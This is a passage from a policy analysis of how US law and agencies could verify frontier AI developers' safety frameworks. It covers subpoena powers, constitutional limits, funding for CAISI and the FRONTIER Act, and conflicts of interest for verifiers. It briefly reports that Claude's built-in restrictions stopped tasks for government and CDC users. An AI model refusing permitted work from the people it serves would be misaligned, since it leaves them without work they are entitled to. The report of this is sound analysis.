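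CAISI can't compel a developer to hand over the access logs, make the engineer available for questioning or run the novice test again. If the developer refuses, CAISI can't seek a court order.

NIST has such powers in another field. After the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST's investigators enter the site of a building failure, inspect records and subpoena evidence. Nobody can use their reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Like Britain's air accident inspectors, the investigators have these powers but are not regulators.

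### What a statute would have to supply

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, thought that a robust federal system for tracking and licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation". Checking frameworks is a smaller job, but a verifier that can overcome a refusal would need at least these things from Congress:

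- **A duty on developers** to keep certain records and hand them over. If the duty covered only handing them over, a developer could truthfully reply that it had kept no logs.
- **A defined scope**, stating which companies and models it covers and which records the verifier can see. "Records needed to check the commitments in the published framework" would include the logs and the raw test results but leave out most of the recipe for training the model.
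- **A procedure** for making a request or an inspection, with a way for the developer to object.
- **Confidentiality rules** that also state what the verifier may publish.
- **A penalty for refusing or lying** that is at least as large as the penalty for breaking the framework. Otherwise a developer with bad logs would do better to withhold them.

The EU's AI Office already has most of this power. In the United States, its scope would probably cause the most argument. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that periodic inspections and standard reports can't keep up with a complex, fast-moving industry, and that regulators need extensive rights to information and should watch each company continuously. A continuous monitor might notice the engineer on the first day, while an annual auditor might take months. But broader and more constant access is harder to defend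 under the constitutional rules on searches.

### Entering the building and demanding the records

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In September 1975, a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, and the inspector had none. A statute allowed inspections without one, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a majority of the Supreme Court held that this part of the statute was unconstitutional.

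The warrant it required is fairly easy to get. The agency has to show only that the inspection meets reasonable standards set in legislation or by the agency itself. It doesn't need evidence that the firm has broken the law, and it can apply without warning the firm. An AI verifier could meet this requirement with a rule that it inspects every large developer once a year and any developer after a serious incident. The majority also noted that employees can report what they see at work, so the Fourth Amendment would not stop the government from using a tip about the engineer.

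Some "closely regulated" businesses don't get even this protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. A Supreme Court majority allowed the search because the state had a substantial interest in regulating the trade, the inspections were necessary to that regulation, and the law substituted for a warrant by giving owners notice of what to expect and limiting the time, place and scope of a visit.

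That case gives some support to surprise inspections at AI companies. New York's rules for dismantling cars were fairly recent, but the majority accepted this partly because the trade itself was fairly recent. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about stone quarries, the Supreme Court had already held that how pervasive and regular the regulation is matters more than its age. However, car junkyards were also a branch of the junk trade, which New York had regulated for many years. Frontier AI is not a branch of an older regulated industry, and it has very little federal regulation of its own. In a 2015 case about hotels in Los Angeles, the Court counted only four industries that it had treated as closely regulated: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards. Congress would therefore be much safer providing for warrants.

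A framework verifier would rarely need to enter a building, because most of its evidence is in records. An agency can subpoena these without a warrant if it has the authority to investigate and the demand is specific and reasonably relevant. Under the hotel case, a business must also have a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it can be punished for refusing. The company can't withhold records on the ground that they would incriminate it, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, but the engineer could refuse to answer questions on that ground.

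Using private verifiers may not avoid these rules. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests that private railways carried out under federal regulations as government searches. A developer could argue the same about inspections by a licensed verifier whose report goes straight to an Under Secretary. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that refuses a verifier access could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the bill gives it no quick way to have a judge decide whether the request was reasonable before the penalties build up. A short clause pausing the penalties during a prompt hearing would mostly fix this weakness.

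### Trade secrets

The logs and test methods may be trade secrets, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to get its pesticides approved. It objected when the law allowed the agency to publish some of these data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and whether it had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the company could reasonably have expected the agency to do with the data.

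From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. From 1978 the law set out in advance how the agency would use and disclose companies' data, and a company that still applied had accepted those terms. In any case, Monsanto could ask for compensation but could not get an order stopping the disclosure.

Congress should therefore set the terms for disclosure before a verifier collects anything. If Congress let CAISI publish secrets that developers had already shared under a promise of confidentiality, the government might have to compensate them. Developers would have a much weaker claim to compensation for data collected later, under published terms.

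It would not disappear, though, especially for models that a company uses only in-house. Monsanto got permission to sell a pesticide in return for its data, while a developer that keeps its model private would get nothing it didn't already have. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Court also refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a benefit that government can exchange for property. A developer would cite that case to argue that its model is an ordinary product, while the government would argue that the model is more like a pesticide.

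The dispute may hardly matter for checking adherence. If a verifier published that an employee used the model nine days before the promised test finished, competitors would learn nothing useful. Showing the underlying logs to an official who must keep them confidential doesn't destroy a secret either.

### Compelled statements

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Courts are fairly lenient when the required statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and concerns the company's own products or services, a test from a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising. They are stricter when a company must give an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess and report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content, even though the state's lawyers would have seen the reports only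 on request.

A law could thus quite safely require the hypothetical developer to report which version it tested, when the test finished and that 36 of 134 novices succeeded. Requiring it to declare that its model poses an unacceptable risk would be much more open to legal challenge. A duty to publish a risk assessment, which both the FRONTIER Act and the state laws include, falls between these. *Congress moves at tech pace* predicts that opponents will attack the bill's transparency duties with the arguments that NetChoice, a technology trade association, has used against internet laws.

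The government could reply that the California case was about material people may lawfully read, whereas a biological weapons test measures what a product can do. Developers might answer that a model's output is also speech. No Supreme Court decision settles this. The verifier could avoid part of the problem by publishing its finding itself, because the developer would then not have to say anything. The FRONTIER Act instead requires developers to publish their audit summaries on their own websites.

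### How judges would read the agency's powers

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an EPA plan to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. The agency had based the plan on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act. The majority held that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. An official who cited NIST's work on standards as the legal basis for blocking AI models would very probably lose in court.

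*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned a federal agency's rule that herring boats pay for the observers who checked their compliance, at up to about $710 a day. The statute clearly allowed the agency to put observers on board but was much less clear about who should pay. Lower courts had deferred to the agency's reading under a doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable view of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine and sent the question of who should pay back to the lower courts.

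If Congress wants evaluators inside AI companies at the companies' expense, the statute should require companies both to admit the evaluators and to pay for them. Congress can still leave technical details to an agency, because *Loper Bright* allows statutes to grant discretion within limits that judges enforce. The FRONTIER Act does this by directing the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks. But if the government and a developer disagreed about whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, a judge would decide what that phrase means without deferring to the agency.

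### The attempt to use the Defense Production Act

The Biden administration tried to require reports from AI developers without a new statute by relying on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War and has repeatedly renewed and broadened. Section 705 lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. These are nearly all the investigative powers a framework verifier could want, but the government can use them only for the purposes of the Act.

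An executive order in October 2023 told the Commerce Department to use this power on AI developers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent them a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed regular reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). A company planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in the next six months would have had to notify the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered the security of the model and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, including self-replication and help with biological weapons.

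Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, points out that the bureau could also have asked about other subjects and sent follow-up questions, which developers would have had seven days to answer. It could therefore have asked the hypothetical developer when the novice test finished and when the first employee got access. The answers would have been confidential, and the rule contained no penalty for a developer that broke its framework.

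Critics argued that the administration was stretching an emergency law about military production. Section 705 had mostly supported one-off studies of particular industries, while the new reports would have continued indefinitely. Bullock thought this was a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal one. Congress had widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes other than military production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis. Developers were the most likely to sue, but they didn't seem inclined to. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted limits on what information the bureau could collect and how it could use it, but neither opposed compulsory reporting in principle.

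No court ruled on the plan. President Trump ended it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, by revoking the executive order before the department had issued a final rule. Bullock had predicted that the requirements would last unless the next administration scrapped them.

A president could try again, but the information power in section 705 isn't permanent. A Congressional Research Service report on the Act lists the sections that never expire, and section 705 is not among them. Congress had extended the rest to 30 September 2026, according to the Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the administration was still turning to the Act in October, to increase fuel production. That month, Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) criticised presidents of both parties for using it to subsidise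 favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Such critics could cite a new reporting rule as another example.

### Which proposals would survive a challenge

H.R. 9363 carries the least legal risk because it doesn't force developers to do anything. The legally soundest mandate is a statute that makes large developers keep records and show them to an auditor who checks whether they follow their safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit comes close. Congress would have authorised it explicitly, and the auditor could request only what it reasonably needs. The Attorney General would have to seek penalties in court, which avoids conflict with a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that limits agencies' power to impose some fines themselves.

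The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers have a slightly weaker legal position. Besides the doubt about penalties for refusing access, a developer could object that Congress had handed government power to private firms. This objection would probably fail, because the Supreme Court has allowed private bodies to assist an agency as long as the agency makes the final decision. Under the bill, verifiers report and recommend, and only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model. The objection would be stronger against a scheme in which private verifiers alone decided whether a company could release its model.

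Powers to block a release would face the hardest legal challenges, even with clear authority from Congress. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), which examines the litigation risks of AI rules, warns that requiring approval may raise questions of procedural due process, meaning a fair chance to contest the decision. Developers could also argue that publishing a model is speech, which the government can rarely forbid in advance. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which come with hearings, time limits and court review, would be easier to defend than the long reviews in the 2024 Act.

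Another executive order would be the weakest basis. Section 705 is a power to gather information, so it could plausibly support compulsory reports about test results, but not a fine for breaking a framework or a ban on a model. The next president could also cancel the whole scheme without going to court, as happened in 2025.

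## The staff and money that verification would need

A legal power to demand a developer's logs and test results would achieve little unless the verifier had staff who could interpret them. Reading other people's reports takes few staff, but repeating the tests takes far more, and most of the bills don't provide for it.

### What the existing institutes have

Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing.

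In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. The House's proposal the next month would instead have cut NIST's budget by about $160 million, or 16 times CAISI's maximum funding, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026).

ABC News reported that CAISI's allocation is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. That implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI, which has given its own figure as £66 million. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but these included lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, and only one of its units specialised in safety. In 2025 the office also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside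 technical help with evaluating risks.

CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. Sources told The Washington Post that the administration pushed out the first, Collin Burns, because he had worked at Anthropic, which the administration was fighting at the time, according to a Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (2026). The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information.

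### What the bills would provide

The three House bills that would give an office some of this work differ widely in the resources they offer:

| | H.R. 9363 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the work | CAISI, as a voluntary evaluator | CAISI, which would also license verifiers | A new Under Secretary |
| Authorised funding | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | None |
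| Fees | None | On verifiers and large developers, to recover the center's costs | On large developers, for registration only |
| Specially paid experts | Up to 15 | No limit | No provision |

These figures are authorisations, which allow Congress to spend money without obliging it to. Appropriators decide each year how much an agency actually gets.

Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" for everything the center would have to do. In June he offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift the cap on experts, but he withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers, Roll Call reported. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill.

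The cap also has a drafting problem. In the House Science Committee's text, the limit of 15 applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", which also covers the center's ordinary employees. Read literally, the text would limit the center to 15 staff of its own. Congress surely doesn't intend this, and could fix it by changing one word.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft in the U.S. House of Representatives was much more generous, but it gave the center 27 duties, including listing high-priority occupations for AI training and studying how AI could help fight fraud. It would also have removed a separate cap that limits NIST as a whole to 15 specially paid experts.

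The sponsors did not carry over any of this funding or hiring authority when they moved the licensing of verifiers to a new office. The fees in the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover only the cost of registering developers. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists nothing on appropriations or hiring. Congress could still fund the new office through the annual spending bills, as it does CAISI. But ordinary federal hiring has averaged about 100 days in recent years, and the new office would have only 180 days to issue three sets of rules, so it would probably have to borrow most of its first staff.

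### How much work there would be

Suppose five very large developers each receive two reports a year from verifiers, and an official needs 30 working days to review each report and the developer's response. The reviews would take 300 person-days a year. If one employee works 200 days a year after leave and training, the office needs the equivalent of one and a half full-time reviewers.

The FRONTIER Act would add to the office's reading, because the Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer and large developers must also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Ten large developers would send 40 summaries a year. Reviewing them at three days each would take 120 person-days, so the office would still need only about two reviewers, plus lawyers and people to handle licences.

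The workload would be uneven, however. If all five developers' reports came in the same month, the office would need about seven people to finish checking them by the end of that month.

Repeating tests changes the total completely. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which dealt only with the pace of AI progress, took about 140 person-days. Suppose the office needs the same amount of time to repeat the main tests in each of four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. The biology test also needs novices, at an assumed $5,000 each for pay, laboratory space and supervision. With staff again at $400,000 a year, the costs of handling the ten reports would be:

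| What the office does | Person-days a year | Full-time staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all ten reports | 300 | 1.5 | $0.6 million |
| Also repeats tests in one area per developer per year, including one trial with 134 novices | 1,000 | 5 | $2.7 million |
| Repeats tests in all four areas for every report, with 134 novices each time | 5,900 | 29.5 | $18.5 million |
| Does the same with 900 novices each time | 5,900 | 29.5 | $57 million |

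These figures are rough and leave out computing, secure offices and lawyers. The work per area could easily be half or double the assumed amount. But repeating everything with the smaller trials would cost $1.85 million per report, not far from the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a moderate audit.

CAISI could read the reports within its present budget. Repeating everything in them would use nearly all of the $20 million in H.R. 9363 and require almost twice as many specialists as the bill allows to receive special pay. The $100 million in the June draft would cover even the largest trials, but the center would still have to recruit the staff.

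Only reading developers' reports would cost the least but miss a lot. An official who read the invented developer's report would see the 27% result and its wide margin of error, but would not learn that a second test gives 45%. Repeating the tests in one area per developer, chosen without warning, looks like the best value. It would cost about $2 million a year more than reading alone, and developers would know that any of their results might be checked.

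Repeat assessments would have to be spot checks anyway, because they are slow. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, whereas the FRONTIER Act's reporting cycle lasts 30 days. Unless Congress allowed more time, the office would get its own results after the deadlines had passed.

Under that bill, private verifiers would do most of the testing and developers would pay them. This would take much of the cost off the public budget, and a private firm can offer whatever salary it likes. But the arrangement wouldn't increase the number of specialists, and the office would still need a few of its own skilled enough to tell a careful assessment from a poor one.

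### Paying and borrowing specialists

The ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs with salaries starting at around $300,000, not counting shares, which at a leading AI company can be worth more than the salary.

H.R. 9363 and the June draft would both let the Commerce Secretary pay experts up to the vice president's salary, which the law sets at about $290,000. That is still below the bottom of Anthropic's pay range. Paying 30 specialists the maximum would add less than $3 million a year to the cost of paying them at the top of the ordinary scale. Raising the cap would therefore cost much less than its prominence in the committee's debate suggests.

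These specialists don't choose jobs on salary alone. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 and has still recruited people from the leading developers. It can offer early access to models and work that affects government decisions. CAISI can offer something similar, but a researcher at Anthropic who is thinking of joining will have noticed what reportedly happened to Burns, and a higher salary doesn't remove the risk of the same thing happening to them.

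Secondments, in which another employer lends staff for a fixed period, reduce the pay problem because the lender can keep paying some or all of the salary. A 1970 law lets universities, state governments and some nonprofits lend people to federal agencies. It doesn't cover companies, which employ most of the relevant experts, and a secondee who expects to return to a developer has a conflict of interest. H.R. 9363 would also let the center exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries. AISI is the natural partner, though its staff would need American clearance for classified work.

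Other agencies can help more quickly. The Energy Department's laboratories employ weapons scientists, and the National Security Agency has experts in cyberattacks. CAISI's existing agreements already allow such people to take part in its tests. Under H.R. 9363, the Commerce Secretary would only report on staffing gaps and recommend remedies such as temporary rotations, so the lending agencies could refuse. The center would most need help judging whether a model might escape human control, but few agencies have anyone to spare who can do that.

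Fees would fund verification but would not supply the staff to do it. Under the June draft, the center could have spent its fee income without a congressional appropriation, giving it some protection against cuts like the one proposed for NIST. But it would have needed a formal rule to set the fees, so the first year's work would still have depended on an appropriation. Charging the companies under review also raises a question about the center's independence.

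### The nuclear comparison

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows how an American regulator can pay for technical staff by charging the industry. By law it recovers nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. In 2025 it charged about $320 an hour for inspections and licence reviews, plus an annual fee of roughly $5 million for each operating reactor. It also stations at least two full-time resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and the operator must give them office space and unrestricted access to the site. The commission reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't get too close to the operator.

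At the NRC's hourly rate, a 30-day review of one report would cost a developer about $77,000. Repeating the tests in all four areas as well would bring the total cost of staff time to about $1.5 million.

If the office also placed two resident inspectors with each of the five developers, the ten extra people, at $400,000 each, would add $4 million to the $18.5 million for repeating all the tests with 134 novices. Split equally, the $22.5 million total would be $4.5 million per developer, slightly less than the annual fee for one reactor. A company that had only just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the fee would add only about 0.14%.

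The comparison is less helpful on what the inspectors would do. A reactor's licence contains detailed technical limits, and the operator needs the NRC's approval to change them. An AI developer writes its own framework and can revise it whenever it likes, and its models change much faster than a reactor does. Two resident inspectors could check dates, approvals and access, but they couldn't repeat a biology trial from the developer's office. They would need a large technical staff to support them, as the NRC's inspectors have.

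The NRC can also recruit from the nuclear navy and the power companies, where people have been learning the work for decades. Frontier AI has no comparable supply of trained inspectors, and developers are competing with government institutes for the people who could do the job.

Finally, the NRC spreads its costs over more than 90 reactors, while the office would have only five developers to charge. If one of them merged with another or fell below the threshold, and the office's costs stayed the same, the fee for each of the remaining four would rise from $4.5 million to more than $5.6 million. An office with so few payers would need a reserve or a regular appropriation in addition to fees. The FRONTIER Act does include one useful part of the nuclear model, which is that a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model until it has registered and paid its fee. Congress could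 extend that fee to cover the rest of the office's work by changing a single sentence.

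## Independence from industry and from political leaders

A verifier funded by fees from developers would depend on the companies it checks, while one funded by taxes would depend on politicians, and either dependence could distort its findings. A private firm may be lenient with a client it wants to keep, and an official may be lenient with a company the government favours or harsh with one it dislikes.

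### How a verifier comes to depend on a developer

The most obvious way a developer can influence an IVO is through payment. Suppose the invented developer's IVO is finishing a report just as the developer chooses an IVO for the next five years, at $3 million a year. The IVO thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping the work if it accepts the 30% threshold, and a 50% chance if it recommends 10%. Its fee for the report is the same either way, but recommending 10% reduces its expected revenue from future work by $6 million (40% of $15 million). The IVO can see this even if the developer never makes a threat.

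*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar conclusion from research on auditing. Auditors chosen by the company they audit tend to be lenient so that it will choose them again. Auditors appointed by a public body can win repeat work by doing the job well, though many also have conflicts of interest, such as consulting work on the side.

Hiring also ties institutes to industry, because many of the people who can judge a frontier model's biology tests have worked for a developer or might want to. An assessor who still owns shares in a former employer could lose money by writing a harsh report about it.

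Shared tests can hide errors even if nobody is biased. If the invented developer gave its novices confusing instructions for using the model, its 27% figure is too low. An IVO that uses the same instructions will probably get a similar figure and seem to confirm the result.

Access matters most to evaluators with no legal right to it. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce "survive on whatever access they can negotiate", according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. An evaluator that publishes a damning review may find it harder to negotiate access the next time.

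### The FRONTIER Act's rules on conflicts of interest

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, deals with access fairly well. A very large developer would have to show its IVO unredacted records on request, and the IVO would have to describe any material limits on its access in its report. The bill is less thorough about money. It sets firmer rules for the annual auditor, who checks adherence, than for the IVO, whose work involves much more judgement:

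| | Annual auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | Auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other | Left to regulations |
| Pay that depends on the findings | Banned | Left to regulations |
| Conflicts among staff | The audit report must disclose them | The IVO audits itself, and its lead assessor certifies that it has no conflicts, as regulations define them |
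| Sources of income | No rule | The IVO reports them to the government |
| Who chooses the verifier | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence |

The Under Secretary could extend the auditor's rules to IVOs, but the bill doesn't require this. To be licensed, an IVO must be independent of the AI industry. This requirement is hard to apply literally to a firm that may get nearly all its income from AI developers, so the Under Secretary will probably have to focus on the firm's ownership and staff.

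Banning pay that depends on the findings would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but it would not remove the $6 million incentive, which comes from the prospect of another contract. The bill does not stop a developer from replacing its IVO after a harsh report, or from asking several IVOs what they think of a 30% threshold before hiring one.

The bill contains a partial remedy. To check a finding, the Under Secretary can require "a licensed IVO" to prepare another report, and this wording seems to allow an IVO the developer did not choose. An IVO that expected a competitor to repeat its work would have more reason to be careful. The bill does not settle who would pay for the second report.

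Accounting has had the same problem for much longer. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) blames the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for frauds at Enron and other clients that cost investors more than $300 billion. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Although the Act still lets companies choose and pay their auditors, it stops auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and makes the lead partner hand over each client after five years. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its finance chief, their former firm must wait a year before auditing the company again. The Under Secretary could write similar rules for IVOs.

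### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by comparison with aviation, arguing that if Boeing found a structural problem while testing a plane, it would not decide alone whether the plane was ready to fly. But the 737 MAX case shows that a manufacturer can greatly influence the checks on its own aircraft.

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). Both times, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled.

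The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but delegates much of the work to the manufacturers' own staff. AirInsight describes how Boeing employees called authorised representatives checked on the FAA's behalf whether designs met its requirements, while still working for Boeing.

A congressional investigation found several cases in which these representatives did not pass important information to the FAA. In some, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but the concerns did not reach the FAA and Boeing did not adequately change the design, Business Jet Traveler reports.

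In a flight simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS activating when it shouldn't, a condition the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) criticised Boeing for withholding this result from the FAA, airlines and pilots, although no rule required the company to share it.

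FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). In a survey, FAA employees said they thought management cared more about helping the industry achieve its goals. The managers were public servants, and Congress had dropped the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mandate in 1996. Public employment and a safety mandate were evidently not enough to keep them independent.

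The committee's Democratic majority staff drew these conclusions (Fortune, 2020). Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, had told Congress that the certification system was "not broken", though he accepted it could be better, according to Good Morning America.

An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's representatives, because it would be a separate company and would send its full report straight to the government. But some of the same failures could still happen. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to provide records "upon request", so an IVO that didn't know about an earlier, worse run of the novice test might never ask for its records. After the crashes, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA without waiting for a request, and a similar duty for AI developers would help IVOs.

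A specialist at the IVO might also notice the confusing instructions but fail to persuade the lead assessor to mention them. Although the lead assessor must certify that the report omits nothing material, the bill does not protect a specialist who tells the government about the disagreement.

### Public or private auditors

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, most of them in the United States, to work out when government does the auditing itself. The regimes ranged from aircraft safety and nuclear cybersecurity to company accounts and radio devices. The researchers scored each industry on the harm it could do to outsiders, how uncertain the risks were, how sensitive the information was and how much it cost to check a company's claims. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market. They were heavily involved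 in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence while government supervised them.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model. Private firms under public supervision could audit governance and security, and run tests that need only an ordinary user's access. Under this arrangement, a private auditor could check the invented developer's access logs, while CAISI or a government-appointed auditor repeated the novice test on a model without safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, firms chosen by the developer would do both.

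This division is sensible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it may appear. The researchers looked at who did the audits and assumed that a regime is more effective when its auditors suit the industry's risks, without measuring whether the audits worked. Aviation is one of their main examples of heavy public involvement, yet the House investigators found Boeing's employees failing to pass on safety concerns, which shows that a public body can be formally in charge at every stage and still depend on the company for information.

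### Who can dismiss the head of the office

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill requires no Senate vote and sets no qualifications or fixed term. An official who makes such an appointment can normally end it, so the Secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary at any time. The June draft would instead have had CAISI's director license the verifiers (DLA Piper, 2026), but that job has proved no more secure.

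Senator Cantwell's framework leaves open who would be in charge, and the Senate negotiators have not settled it either. Britain's AISI answers to ministers, and the EU's AI Office answers to the European Commission. The attorneys general who enforce the laws in California, New York and Illinois are elected, so the president can't dismiss them. But they have political interests of their own, and suing an unpopular company may win them votes.

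The Commerce Department also promotes American business, and since 2025 it has run a programme to increase exports of American AI. Suppose that a week before the Secretary leads a trade mission to sell the invented developer's model abroad, an IVO warns that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary about suspending the model but can ignore the advice. The Secretary might well act properly, but suspending the model would hurt the department's own efforts to export it.

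Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. In 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both for nuclear power, and gave the regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Commerce still has advantages, since it already has CAISI's technical staff and developers are used to working with it, but these are mainly reasons to start there. H.R. 9363 at least allows for a study of whether to move CAISI later.

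### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, shows why a developer might distrust a government verifier, although the dispute was over a contract rather than a safety test. In autumn 2025, the department asked to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

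On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude's use or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. In early March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

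Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the designations were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo, completed after Trump and Hegseth had given their orders. The official who wrote it warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access or change a model once the department is running it. The day after the formal designation, the same official was still negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

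A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority pointed out that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

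The government's argument has some merit, because an army needs to know that its equipment will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer replied in the appeal that the department could buy from someone else.

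The two rulings are partly compatible because they concern different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". But the judges also disagreed about the government's motives, and the laws' wording does not explain that disagreement.

Neither ruling was about CAISI or gives any reason to think its scientists would change a result under pressure. However, government lawyers repeatedly cited in court a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. They did so even though Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. A developer might reasonably fear that a bad test result it shared with a verifier would be used in an unrelated dispute.

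Political pressure could also help a developer. If officials persuaded a verifier to overlook a favoured company's 45%, the company would have no reason to sue, and the public might never find out.

### Remedies

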